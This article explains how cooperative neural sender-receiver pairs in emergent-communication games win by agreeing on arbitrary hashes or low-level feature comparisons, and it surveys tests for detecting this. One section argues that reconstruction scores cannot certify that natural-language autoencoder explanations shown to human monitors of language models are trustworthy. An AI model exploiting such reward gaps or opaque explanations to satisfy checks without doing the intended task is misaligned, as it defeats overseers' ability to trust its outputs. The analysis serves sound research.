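# Degenerate agreement in cooperative neural agent pairs: how two agents succeed without learning the intended task

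## The games two agents play and what a false success is

Emergent communication is the study of artificial agents that develop their own code because a task rewards them for communicating. The usual experiment has two neural networks, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees something and sends a message, the receiver acts on the message, and both earn the same reward when the action is right. The messages have no preset meaning. Some researchers use such pairs as models of how human language began. Others hope the networks will learn useful concepts, such as the difference between a dog and a chair, without labelled examples.

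In degenerate agreement, two networks succeed together while using little or nothing of the intended concept, which is the property of the input that the designer wanted them to learn. They can earn the reward in nearly every round by computing the same arbitrary function of their inputs and matching the results.

### The rules

These games descend from one that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, works through a small version. Nature picks one of three states. The sender observes the state and sends one of three signals, and the receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses one of three acts. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. A perfect code might use signal 3 for state 1, signal 2 for state 2 and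 signal 1 for state 3. Any reshuffling of the signals works just as well, so there are six perfect codes with equal payoffs, and what each signal means is purely a matter of convention.

A referential game replaces the abstract states with objects, one of which the receiver has to pick out. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) showed two networks a pair of photographs of different kinds of object, such as a cat and an apple. One was the target and the other the distractor. The sender was told which was the target and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got this symbol and the same photographs in random order, and chose one photograph. Both networks received a reward of 1 if it chose the target and 0 otherwise.

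In many other versions the sender sees only the target, and the receiver has far more candidates to choose from. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020), a naming scheme and software framework for these games, describes one with 127 distractors and messages of up to 14 symbols. What the sender sees limits what it can communicate. For example, it can use a symbol for "the brighter one" only if it sees both pictures. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) lists more papers under the referential game than under any other type, and *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark.

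The same-or-different game gives the receiver one picture instead of a set. Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input*, generated images of single objects in eight colours and five shapes, with 100 variations of each combination. The sender saw one image and described it with a string of symbols. The receiver saw another image, read the string and said whether the two images showed the same kind of object. The training signal was whether that answer was correct.

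In a reconstruction game, the receiver sees only the message and has to produce the target from it. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) define the penalty in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* as the squared distance between the receiver's output and the original input, so the penalty is smaller when the output is closer to the input.

### How a pair learns

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, each in the direction that reduces its error. This doesn't work directly when agents send discrete symbols, because a choice among symbols has no gradient to follow. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solutions. With reinforcement learning, the sender samples a symbol from its current probabilities, and after the round the update makes that symbol more likely for that input in proportion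 to the reward. The receiver can learn the same way or by supervised training, since the experimenter knows which candidate was the target.

The alternative is to replace the discrete choice of symbol during training with a smooth approximation, known as Gumbel-Softmax, so that the receiver's error can pass back through the message into the sender's weights. This makes training more stable, but Rita and colleagues consider it less realistic because the networks learn "as if they were mentally connected". *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses this method for a deliberately simple sender and receiver.

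Whichever training method the experimenter picks, the weight updates depend only on how well the receiver did, not on what the messages mean.

### Agreement on an arbitrary function

In degenerate agreement, the sender applies a function f to the target and sends the result as its message. The receiver computes f for each candidate and picks the one whose value equals the message, guessing among them if several match. The function f need not have anything to do with the intended concept.

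Ben Zion and colleagues showed that this receiver is the best possible one for any given sender in the referential game. If k of the candidates share the message that arrived, it gives each of them probability 1/k and the rest zero. (They also proved that the pair can reach the best possible score with an arbitrary f.) Training therefore pushes the receiver to copy the sender's function, whatever that function is. Mimicry is a good name for this process, in which one agent learns to reproduce the other's function of the input. A real receiver does not run f as a separate step. The one that Lazaridou and colleagues built turned the symbol and each photograph into vectors and favoured the photograph whose vector best fitted the symbol's, which has the same effect once the pair is winning.

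For example, suppose a pair of agents is given eight pictures, four of animals and four of vehicles. The designer wants the agents to learn to distinguish animals from vehicles, but they instead sort the pictures into four bands of average brightness and use one symbol for each band.

| Picture | Intended concept | Average brightness (0 to 100) | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | animal | 12 | A |
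| Black lorry | vehicle | 18 | A |
| Brown bear | animal | 31 | B |
| Motorbike | vehicle | 36 | B |
| Fox | animal | 55 | C |
| Red bus | vehicle | 59 | C |
| Swan | animal | 84 | D |
| White van | vehicle | 90 | D |

Suppose the target is the swan and the distractor is the motorbike. The sender measures 84 and sends D. The receiver measures both candidates, finds that only the swan is in band D, and picks it. An onlooker sees the receiver correctly choose an animal over a vehicle.

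Now suppose the distractor is equally likely to be any of the other seven pictures. The brightness pair has to guess only when the distractor falls in the target's band, which happens one time in seven, so it wins 13 rounds in 14, or 93%. A pair that had learned what the designer wanted, with one symbol for animals and another for vehicles, would have to guess whenever both pictures were of the same kind. That happens three times in seven, so this pair would win 11 rounds in 14, or 79%, and earn less reward than the brightness pair.

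### Constant, hash and partial protocols

A trained pair's protocol is its mapping from inputs to messages, and protocols can miss the intended concept in quite different ways.

A constant protocol gives every input the same message or answer. Game theorists have long known this pattern. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines a pooling equilibrium as one in which every type of sender sends the same signal, and a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's signal does not depend on what it knows and the receiver's action does not depend on the signal. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a referential game with two candidates, a constant message gives 50% accuracy, so the failure is easy to see. It is harder to see when one answer is usually right. Early in training, the agents of Choi and colleagues each produced the same message for every object, and the receiver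 always answered "different". This was right about 75% of the time because the experimenters had made most of the pairs different.

Pairs start in this state because a sender gains nothing from informative signals until the receiver responds to them, and a receiver gains nothing from responding until the signals are informative. Cope and McBurney (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*. Their remedy is to add useful signals from an outside source. The receiver learns to respond to those signals, and the sender then benefits from copying them. "Mimicry" here has another sense, the copying of observable signals, and in their simulations it could help cooperative communication get started.

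A hash protocol identifies individual inputs by arbitrary low-level features, much as a hash function in computing assigns a file a short code unrelated to its subject. The brightness code is an example. Message B narrows eight pictures down to two, which provides two of the three bits needed to identify the picture. But animal and vehicle remain equally likely, so the message provides no information about the concept.

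That last claim needs qualifying when there are eight symbols, one for each picture, because anyone with the complete list of symbols and pictures could look up the category. But the list wouldn't give the category of a ninth picture, such as a grey rabbit of brightness 33, because brightness has no bearing on whether a thing is alive. The pair would handle the rabbit well, since both networks can measure its brightness.

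Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, measured something close to this in trained pairs. Their sender and receiver played a reference game with coloured shapes, using concepts such as "red triangle". The receiver was right 97% of the time, but the adjusted mutual information between messages and concepts was 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1 that corrects for chance overlap. The sender used very different messages for different red triangles. When Mu and Goodman changed the game so that the two networks saw different examples of a shared concept, accuracy fell to 88% and the score rose to 0.66. Choi and colleagues observed a hash that was temporary. Around the time accuracy first exceeded 90%, each agent used between 40 and 80 names for a single kind of object, apparently tracking differences between pixels. Later in the same run, each used between one and four.

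The best-known case is a dispute over the photographs game. Lazaridou and colleagues had grouped objects by the symbol they most often drew and checked the groups against 20 human categories such as weapon and mammal. In their best setting, 46% of objects matched the majority category of their group, against 19% by chance, which they took as tentative evidence that the symbols carried sensible meanings. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the game and compared which pictures each network represented as similar. These similarities had a correlation of 0.98 between the two networks, but only 0.33 between each network and the original image features. Two photographs of avocados with similar input features were far apart in the sender's representation, while a cabin in a field and a telephone were nearly identical. They also found that the pairs of networks could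 communicate about random noise.

These findings are compatible. The agents received the photographs as features from a network trained to classify objects, and almost any function of such features will carry some information about category. Agreement can be more or less degenerate, and a score above chance does not show that the pair relies on the concept.

A partial protocol uses only part of the intended concept. In Skyrms's pure case, the sender has one signal for state 1 and another for both states 2 and 3. In early trials by Choi and colleagues, the agents communicated colour but ignored shape, and still got about nine rounds in ten right. Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, found that agents described objects by a random subset of their features. Agents with a partial protocol have learned part of the task, and they lose little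 accuracy when few rounds depend on the missing part.

The cases can be hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. One type of sender in the experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues used just two symbols and won 99% of its games, and the symbols seemed to mean roughly "living" and "non-living". A partial protocol that only sorted each picture into one of two bins could not explain that result, because two random pictures would share a bin about half the time or more, the receiver would then have to guess, and success could not go much above 75%. The sender saw both pictures, so it was presumably comparing them, with one symbol for whichever lay further along some scale, though that scale may not have been anything like "living".

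### Whether the pair has failed at all

One could fairly object to calling any of this failure, since the receiver's task was to find the target and it did. For someone studying how codes arise, a brightness code is a result like any other. Rita and colleagues advise experimenters to reward only communication success, not a preferred kind of language, because the aim is to see which features emerge unprompted.

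The objection is right about the networks, which have no obligation to the designer's intentions and no information about them beyond the reward. The problem is a mismatch between the reward and the designer's aim. A designer who wants the agents to tell animals from vehicles, but rewards any successful match, is rewarding a different task. The agents' success is false only relative to the designer's aim, so a linguist and an engineer could judge the same trained pair differently and both be correct.

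The gap is a current problem in work on overseeing language models. A natural language autoencoder is a reconstruction game between two models. One writes an English explanation of a third model's internal activation, which is a vector of numbers, and the other rebuilds the vector from the explanation. The designers want a human monitor to be able to trust the explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify that the explanation is trustworthy. If the explanations are consistently relabelled and the second model undoes the relabelling, every score stays the same, but a human reads different claims.

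Denamganaï also tested two released autoencoders by having a language-model judge pick a true account of a conversation from among similar but false ones. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for the other when it read the autoencoders' explanations, but at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. A private code between the two models did not account for the shortfall. Denamganaï attributes it to training that never required explanations to rule out false alternatives.

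## Why the reward accepts agreement on a meaningless function

The brightness pair won more rounds than the animal-and-vehicle pair because it had four messages and the other pair had two. The advantage of having more messages is much bigger in larger games, and a short calculation gives its size.

### How often a hash wins

Suppose a referential game has d candidates, each equally likely to be the target, and the sender sees only the target. As with the brightness pair, the sender sends the value of a shared function for the target, and the receiver picks a candidate with the same value, choosing at random if several match. Here, though, the function has K possible values, so there are K possible messages.

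The d candidates fall into groups that share a message. The target is in a given group of g candidates with probability g/d, and the receiver then picks the target with probability 1/g. Each group therefore adds 1/d to the chance of success, whatever its size, so the success rate is the number of different messages among the candidates divided by d.

Now let the function be a random uniform hash, which gives each candidate any of the K messages with equal probability and independently of the others. A particular message is absent from all d candidates with probability (1 − 1/K)^d, so on average K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^d) different messages occur. Dividing by d gives the formula:

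success rate = K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^d) / d

With two candidates and 100 messages, this is 100 × (1 − 0.99²) / 2, or 99.5%. With 128 candidates and 2,048 messages, it is about 97%. A channel with 2,048 messages is small, since it needs only eleven-symbol strings from a two-letter alphabet.

A sender that names only the target's class does far worse. Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, trained pairs on a game with 128 candidates from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In a typical round, about 13 of the 127 distractors belong to the target's class, and a receiver that knows only the class has to guess among those and the target. The formula gives a success rate of about 8%, because ten equally common classes act as ten equally common messages.

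| What the sender communicates | Messages (K) | Success with 2 candidates | Success with 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant protocol) | 1 | 50% | 0.8% |
| One of ten classes | 10 | 95% | 7.8% |
| A hash with 100 values | 100 | 99.5% | 57% |
| A hash with 2,048 values | 2,048 | 99.98% | 97% |

The comparison is with a sender that names only the class. A sender that also distinguished about 205 variants within each class, using details such as colour and pose, would have roughly 2,048 messages and win about 97% of its rounds, the same as the hash. So the reward neither penalises nor favours a pair for knowing the classes.

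In Mihai and Hare's experiments, the sender could use up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which allows billions of messages. They describe hash codes as "very clearly an optimal" way to play. When they trained both networks entirely from scratch, the receiver picked the right image 89% of the time. They then counted how many of the receiver's five top-ranked candidates belonged to the target's class. They reckoned that an almost ideal hash would score close to 1 and a pair that fully captured the class would score 5. The trained pair scored 1.53, which slightly overstates what it learned about class. A tenth of the distractors share the target's class, and some will reach the other four places by chance, so pure hashing should score about 1.4.

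### What the best protocols have in common

Ben Zion and colleagues prove a more general result about the referential game, which they call the discrimination game. They assume that the distractors are drawn independently from the same distribution as the target, and that the receiver is unrestricted, meaning it can compute any function of the message and the candidates. The receiver assigns a probability to each candidate, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the target. The penalty is 0 if the receiver gave the target a probability of 1, and log 2 if it split its probability equally between the target and one other candidate.

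Their argument starts with the best receiver for a fixed sender. This receiver divides its probability equally among the k candidates that share the message. Before the message arrives, every candidate is equally likely to be the target. The message rules out the candidates that the sender would have described differently and leaves the rest equally likely. Under a logarithmic penalty, a receiver does best on average by reporting the true probabilities, which here are 1/k each.

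Lemma 5.3 gives the average penalty for a sender paired with this receiver. In any one round the penalty is log k, where k counts the target and every distractor that shares its message. If the sender uses message m with frequency P(m), then each distractor has probability P(m) of sharing it. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution with d − 1 trials. Averaging over the messages gives:

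average penalty = sum over all m of P(m) × E[log(1 + Binomial(d − 1, P(m)))]

With two candidates, this is log 2 times the sum of the squared message frequencies. The formula depends only on how often each message is sent, not on which inputs produce it. A sender that groups photographs by species and one that groups them by the colour of a single pixel therefore have the same best score if their message frequencies are the same.

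Corollary 5.4 shows that when the number of messages is finite, any sender that uses all of them equally often can reach the lowest possible penalty. The proof shows that each term of the sum is a convex function of P(m), meaning that its graph curves upwards. Because the values of P(m) must add up to 1, the sum is smallest when they are equal. For example, with two candidates and four messages, the sum of squares is 0.25 if the sender uses all four equally, and 0.33 if it uses one message half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time.

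The same conclusion holds for a plain reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. By the counting argument above, message m adds (1 − (1 − P(m))^d)/d to the success rate. This function is concave in P(m), so the total is largest when all messages are equally frequent.

### Semantic consistency

Ben Zion and colleagues say that an optimal protocol can be meaningless, and they define meaning as semantic consistency. A protocol is semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are closer together on average, in squared Euclidean distance, than two inputs picked at random. Equivalently, inputs that share a message vary less, on average, than the inputs as a whole.

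Theorem 5.5 states that there is a discrimination game in which some optimal protocols fail this condition, even though consistent protocols are available. The proof uses an example with twelve equally likely inputs, the numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, and six messages. The sender uses a different message for each pair of a number and its negative. Each message is used one sixth of the time, so the protocol is optimal by Corollary 5.4. But each pair averages 0, as does the whole set, so the average variance within a pair is the same as the variance of the whole set, 15.2.

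A more sensible sender would give neighbouring numbers the same message, for example 1 and 2, or −3 and −4. That would reduce the variance within the pairs to 0.25. It wouldn't earn any more reward, because with one distractor both senders win 91.7% of their rounds. (In the reconstruction game, by contrast, Ben Zion and colleagues prove under similar assumptions that every optimal protocol is semantically consistent.)

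The theorem's weak point is that it uses distance as a stand-in for meaning. In the example, a number and its negative have the same absolute value, which many people would regard as a good concept. The brightness code has the opposite problem. Pictures of similar brightness are closer in their pixel values than random pictures are, so the code would probably count as semantically consistent, even though it gives no information about whether a picture shows an animal. Ben Zion and colleagues present consistency only as a prerequisite for meaningful communication, and suggest that distances between the features of a pretrained network may work better than distances between pixels.

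Corollary 5.4 is therefore the more useful result for a game designer. It involves no measure of meaning. A protocol that ignores the intended concept, whatever that concept is, can be optimal as long as it spreads the inputs evenly over the messages. But the result assumes independent distractors, and choosing distractors by category changes which confusions reduce the pair's reward.

### When one bit is enough

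So far the sender has seen only the target. If it sees the distractor as well, two messages are enough to win almost every round.

Let s be any number that both networks can compute from a picture, such as its average brightness or the value of one feature. The sender sends A if the target has the higher value of s and B if it has the lower. The receiver computes s for both pictures and picks accordingly. This method can fail only when the two values are equal or nearly equal. The message provides the one bit the receiver lacks, which picture is the target, without describing either picture.

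The strategy also works with more candidates. A sender that sees all 128 can send the target's brightness rank, which requires 128 distinct messages and wins every round if there are no ties. A uniform hash with the same number of messages wins about 63% of rounds.

In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) found trained agents doing this. Their sender saw a target and one other image and chose a single symbol. With only two symbols to choose from, the agents still came close to solving the game, and learned it faster than agents with larger vocabularies. The researchers inspected the sender's weights and found that it was comparing low-level features. For instance, it might use the first symbol whenever the value in one dimension was greater in the target than in the other image. They called this "cheating" in a sense, but acknowledged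 that it was the best strategy with so few symbols.

They also devised a measure that detects it. A symbol is referentially inconsistent if the sender uses it both when an image is the target and when the same image is the distractor. Someone who says "red" to distinguish a ball from a blue cup shouldn't also say "red" to distinguish something else from that ball. When the sender had two symbols, both were inconsistent on all three sets of images, but when it had 100, at most 5% were. A low score shows only that the sender isn't comparing the pictures, since a hash of the target alone would also score low.

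The same paper offers a reasonable defence of the inconsistent symbols: people use relative descriptions too. "The smiling one" means the Mona Lisa when the other picture is of a frowning face, but means the other picture when that one shows a broad grin. The objection to the agents' code is then that "higher in dimension 3" is useless outside the game, while "more smiling" is not.

### The photographs game again

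Lazaridou and colleagues' game with photographs also showed the sender both pictures, so it allowed the same strategy. They tried an "informed" sender, which had filters that combined the two pictures feature by feature, and an "agnostic" sender, a generic network with no built-in way of combining them. The agnostic sender won 99% of its games with two symbols, and it used only two in all four settings, even when 100 were available. The informed sender used between 10 and 58 symbols and won 100%. The two earned nearly the same reward, so the richer vocabulary must have come largely from the network's design.

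Lazaridou and colleagues compared the symbols with human categories by measuring purity, the share of objects that match the majority category of their group. Purity was between 32% and 46% for the informed sender and between 19% and 21% for the agnostic one. All values were significantly above chance, and the researchers interpreted even the two-symbol code, which roughly separated living from non-living things, as partly semantic.

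But the size of the effect is doubtful. The paper reports that the agnostic sender's purity was 15 percentage points above chance, which can't be right for two groups. For two groups to reach a purity of 20%, at least one category must contain 10% of the objects. Any random split into two groups would then have a purity of at least 10%, so the excess is about 10 points at most. The paper gives the same 15-point figure for all four settings although the purities differ, which suggests that 15% is the chance level itself. In that case, the agnostic sender was only 4 to 6 points above chance, and chance for the best of the informed senders was 27% rather than 19%.

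We would expect a small excess from a comparing sender. An object with a high value of s will have the higher value in most rounds, so it will usually receive symbol A when it is the target. Grouping objects by their most frequent symbol therefore splits them into a high half and a low half, even though the sender never sorted them. The features came from a network trained to recognise objects, so the high half could easily contain more animals than the low half.

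### What training reaches

The theorems describe the best protocols, which trained networks may not find. *Emergent Communication* (2022) considers whether the odd features of emergent codes come from failures of learning, such as overfitting, or from limitations of the game itself, and separates the loss into an information term and a co-adaptation term. Corollary 5.4 shows that the game itself is enough to explain degenerate agreement, so perfect training would not remove it.

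In practice, pairs fall well short of the optimum. Ben Zion and colleagues trained pairs with 40 distractors and a channel of 10,000 possible messages. On images of single coloured shapes, the pairs used about 252 different messages and picked the target 62% of the time. If they had used those 252 messages equally often and the receiver had been perfect, they would have been right 92% of the time. On handwritten digits, they used about 402 messages and were right 79% of the time, compared with a possible 95%. Ben Zion and colleagues note that their theory doesn't account for the small number of messages.

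The codes were not completely arbitrary either. Images that shared a message varied less than images in random groups of the same sizes, by 18% for the shapes and 31% for the digits. Some of this order may have come from the image encoder and not from the game. Both networks received the images through this encoder, which had already learned to compress them and whose weights stayed fixed during the game.

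Another finding may help explain why pairs use so few messages. In one task in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), the sender has to communicate an n-bit number, and the receiver already knows k of the bits. Trained pairs tended to transmit only about the n − k missing bits, although the sender could transmit the whole number. In the photographs game the receiver is missing one bit, which fits the agnostic sender's two symbols but not the informed sender's 58. Later evidence also suggests that this is a tendency and not a strict rule. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* compared many emergent codes and found a correlation of 0.57 between accuracy and entropy, a measure of how much information the messages carry, but did not describe this as strict minimisation.

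A recent experiment with language models shows that a pair can fail to find a good code even when one is available. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, had two models from different companies play a referential game without changing their weights. An optimiser rewrote each model's instructions based on its wins and losses. The harder version had 216 objects, 256 possible messages and 20 candidates, so a sender could give every object its own message. But under the sender's final instructions, 124 of the objects shared a message with at least one other object. The pair won 11% of its rounds on new objects, against 5% by chance.

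The receiver could use a good code. When Anand and colleagues gave it a sender's rule directly, its accuracy rose from 6% to 97%. The pair had difficulty reaching such a code. Lemma 5.3 assumes that the sender has the best possible receiver, but a receiver that is still guessing wins equally rarely with a good code and a bad one. A sender that reuses messages can then score better by luck. When Anand and colleagues added a penalty for giving two objects the same message, four out of seven attempts settled on a code with few collisions. In the other three, the optimiser proposed a workable code at its first step but rejected it because the receiver couldn't yet read it.

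### Why low-level features come early

If many protocols are equally good, the one a pair learns depends on which is easiest to find. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that an easy way to win is to build hash codes from very low-level visual content, perhaps even pixels.

Mihai and Hare's experiments provide good evidence that the reward accepts agreement on a meaningless function. In one version, they gave both agents an image-processing network with random weights and never trained it. The pair still picked the right image out of 128 in 95% of rounds, compared with 89% for a pair that learned its visual features during the game. Even an untrained network computes many functions of the pixels, and their values differ from one picture to the next. The agents only have to learn to turn a few of these values into symbols. To use object categories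 such as cars or frogs, they would first have to learn features that distinguish those categories, and the reward gives them no reason to do so while simpler features are enough to win the game.

Choi and colleagues' training record shows the order in which one pair of agents found its codes. In their same-or-different game, the sender built its message one symbol at a time, choosing the symbol that most increased its own network's confidence that the message fitted the image. The agents swapped roles every round, and only the current receiver's weights changed.

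| Training round | Accuracy | Names each agent used for one kind of object | Overlap between the two agents' names (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 66% | 1, the same for every object | 0.0 |
| 6,940 | 93% | 40 to 80 | 0.0 |
| 16,760 | 98% | 1 to 4 | 0.82 |

At round 40 the pair had a constant protocol. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a pair can stay in such a state because babbling is an equilibrium, and that a larger channel won't help it leave.

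By round 6,940 the agents were communicating, but they used the dozens of pixel-dependent names described earlier. They had no names in common, although each could understand the other.

This wasn't a pure hash, however. Choi and colleagues had chosen the mix of image pairs so that neither colour nor shape alone would be enough. On that mix, a pair of agents that communicated only colour would be right about 78% of the time, and one that communicated only shape about 66%. An accuracy of 93% means the messages already contained both, along with a good deal of irrelevant detail.

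Over the next 10,000 rounds the agents dropped most of that detail and came to share a small set of names, with the beginning mostly indicating shape and the end indicating colour. This change could still lower the training loss, which kept falling until about round 15,000, well after accuracy had passed 90%. The two agents usually saw different images of an object, so the exact pixels in the sender's image didn't help the receiver and made the messages harder to learn. In the photographs game, both agents saw the same pictures, so pixel-level details were as useful as anything else. A pair that already won 99% of its games had almost nothing to gain by replacing those details with categories.

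## How to test whether a pair has learned the task

A pair can win nearly every round by using a hash, by comparing some low-level feature, or by using the intended concept, and a designer can't tell which from the success rate. In 2018 Bouchacourt and Baroni tried to find out by examining how the two networks represent pictures, and several later tests build on their experiments.

### Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiments

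They rebuilt the photographs game with the "informed" sender, a vocabulary of 100 symbols and 463 kinds of object, such as beavers and bayonets. They used 100 photographs of each kind for training and about 10 more for testing. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from a pretrained vision network.

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agent pairs on two versions of the game, using 100 random starting points for each. In the same-image game, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the different-image game, the receiver saw other photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. A run counted as successful if the pair won at least 80% of its validation rounds. The same-image game had 96 successful runs, and the different-image game had only 19.

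They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. Each agent converts a photograph into its own vector. For each agent, they listed the cosine similarities between the vectors of every pair of test photographs. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between two such lists, which measures how closely their rank orders match. It is 1 if both agents rank the pairs of photographs in the same order from most to least alike. Because RSA compares only the similarities, it can also compare an agent with the original 4,096 numbers.

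| Game | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image | 96 successful | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same image | 4 failed | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different image | 19 successful | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different image | 81 failed | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, the pairs that learned to communicate agreed with each other almost perfectly and moved away from the input.

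Photographs of the same kind became less alike in the sender's representation. This is evidence against an innocent explanation for the drift, in which the agents might have become better at categories because they never had to distinguish one dog from another and so stopped representing differences between dogs. That should have made photographs of the same kind more alike. Their average similarity, in standard deviations above the mean for all pairs, fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the sender's representation. For broader classes such as mammals and furniture, it fell from 0.61 to 0.30. The different-image game gave somewhat better results, 1.07 for the same kind and 0.75 for the broader classes.

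The two pairs of pictures mentioned earlier show how large the changes could be. The two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, but −0.27 for the sender and −0.59 for the receiver. The similarity between the cabin and the telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver.

Finally, Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the best run from each game on both games and on noise, where random numbers replaced the photographs' features. A pair that guessed would win 50% of the time.

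| Trained on | Tested on same images | Tested on different images | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

They concluded that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information. This seems a little too strong, because the pair trained only on identical photographs still won 72% of its rounds when the two agents saw different ones. It could do this only by using some property that different photographs of a beaver tend to share, although that property might be a river in the background.

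They also ran a target-swap test, showing the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors with each vector in turn as the target. The sender's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs, which they took as a sign that it was comparing the two inputs rather than describing the target. But a sender that hashed the target alone into 100 equally common symbols would also change its symbol 99% of the time. Their remark that they saw the same patterns with vocabularies of as few as two symbols is better support, because a two-symbol hash of the target would change only half the time. A more direct test is to change only the distractor. If the symbol changes, the sender must be taking the distractor into account.

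### A replication with newer vision networks

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, repeated the analysis with features from DINOv2, a more recent vision network that learned without labels. In their game, the distractor came from the same category as the target. The sender saw only the target, so it couldn't compare the two, and it described the target with up to two symbols from a vocabulary of 40.

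The agents' representations again became more like each other and less like the input during training. This happened with all 42 tested combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and with features from two other vision networks, CLIP and ResNet. The drift was largest with CLIP and smaller with larger vocabularies.

These pairs also did better than chance on noise. This adds to the earlier result because the sender saw only the target, so it couldn't have won by saying which input had more of some feature, and its messages must have described the noise itself.

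The agent pairs did about as well on noise as on Winoground, a set of 400 pairs of pictures whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest using strict tests like Winoground. But the two pictures in each pair usually differ in colour and background as well, so a hash could distinguish them without any information about what hit what.

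### What the noise test can and cannot show

The noise test is easy to run, and success shows that a pair's protocol works where there are no objects to communicate about, but it doesn't prove that the pair ignores concepts when it sees real pictures. Suppose that both agents compute a score for how much an input resembles an animal, and the sender signals whether the target has the higher score. This pair uses the intended concept on photographs, but it also succeeds on noise, because the same calculation still gives every input a score and two scores will almost never be equal. Bouchacourt and Baroni's study found stronger evidence against concepts, because photographs of the same kind became less alike in the agents' internal representations.

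Failure on noise doesn't rule out a hash either. The brightness pair from the first section, for example, sorts pictures into four bands. A noise picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 random values, and their average varies between pictures only about 1/400 as much as a single value does. Almost all noise pictures would therefore fall in the same band, and the pair would drop to chance. A designer who relied on the noise test would accept this pair even though it has learned nothing about animals.

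The noise score can depend heavily on whether the agents share a vision network, as *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) shows. In that study, the sender chose one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors. When the two agents shared a vision network, they won 93% of rounds on photographs and 85% on noise. When each had its own, they won 91% on photographs but only 43% on noise, probably because training made the separate networks agree on photographs but nothing made them agree on noise. If the networks had diverged a little more on noise, the test would have missed a hash that worked well on photographs.

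A similar caution applies to *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023), in which agents performed at chance on noise images. The agents used frozen vision networks, most of them trained to classify objects. Their chance performance is consistent with a protocol based on high-level features. But if a vision network turns all noise images into nearly the same vector, no protocol built on it could distinguish them, whatever features it used for photographs.

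It helps to check how different the noise inputs look to the agents before interpreting a failure. Another option is to cut photographs into small squares, shuffle them, and show both agents the same shuffled image. This destroys the objects but keeps the colours and average brightness, so the brightness pair would keep winning.

### A sequence of tests

The noise test can pass a pair that hasn't learned the task or fail one that has, so a designer needs several tests that fail in different ways. The table lists them in a sensible order, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

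| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each message with one from another round | Whether the receiver's choice depends on the message | What the message is about |
| Play on noise | Whether the protocol works without any concept | Whether the pair uses the concept on real pictures |
| Play on new categories | Whether the protocol extends beyond the training categories | Whether it is a hash, since a hash extends too |
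| Show the agents different pictures of the same kind | Whether the pair uses something those pictures share | Whether that is the concept or, say, a typical background |
| Compare messages or choices with categories | Whether they carry information about category | Whether the pair relies on category or on a feature that goes with it |
| Measure RSA against the input | Whether the agents preserve the input's similarities | Whether they use those similarities to communicate |
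| Measure topographic similarity | Whether similar inputs get similar messages | Whether the similarity concerns the concept |
| Bring in an unfamiliar partner | Whether the protocol depends on one partner's habits | Whether a protocol that others can learn is meaningful |
| Edit the picture | Which properties change the message | The effect of properties that nobody thought to edit |

### Whether the messages matter

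An agent's messages can look informative without affecting the other agent's behaviour. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change another agent's behaviour. They trained two agents on a game where both saw a random table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose actions. The messages gave information about the sender's next action.

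When Lowe and colleagues replaced every message throughout training with a random one before the other agent received it, the link between an agent's message and its own action was just as strong. With the smallest payoff tables, the mutual information between the two was 0.20 with or without the replacement. It fell to 0.03 when they used separate networks for messages and actions, so the link came mostly from sharing one network. In at least 89% of test games, changing the message had almost no effect on what the other agent did.

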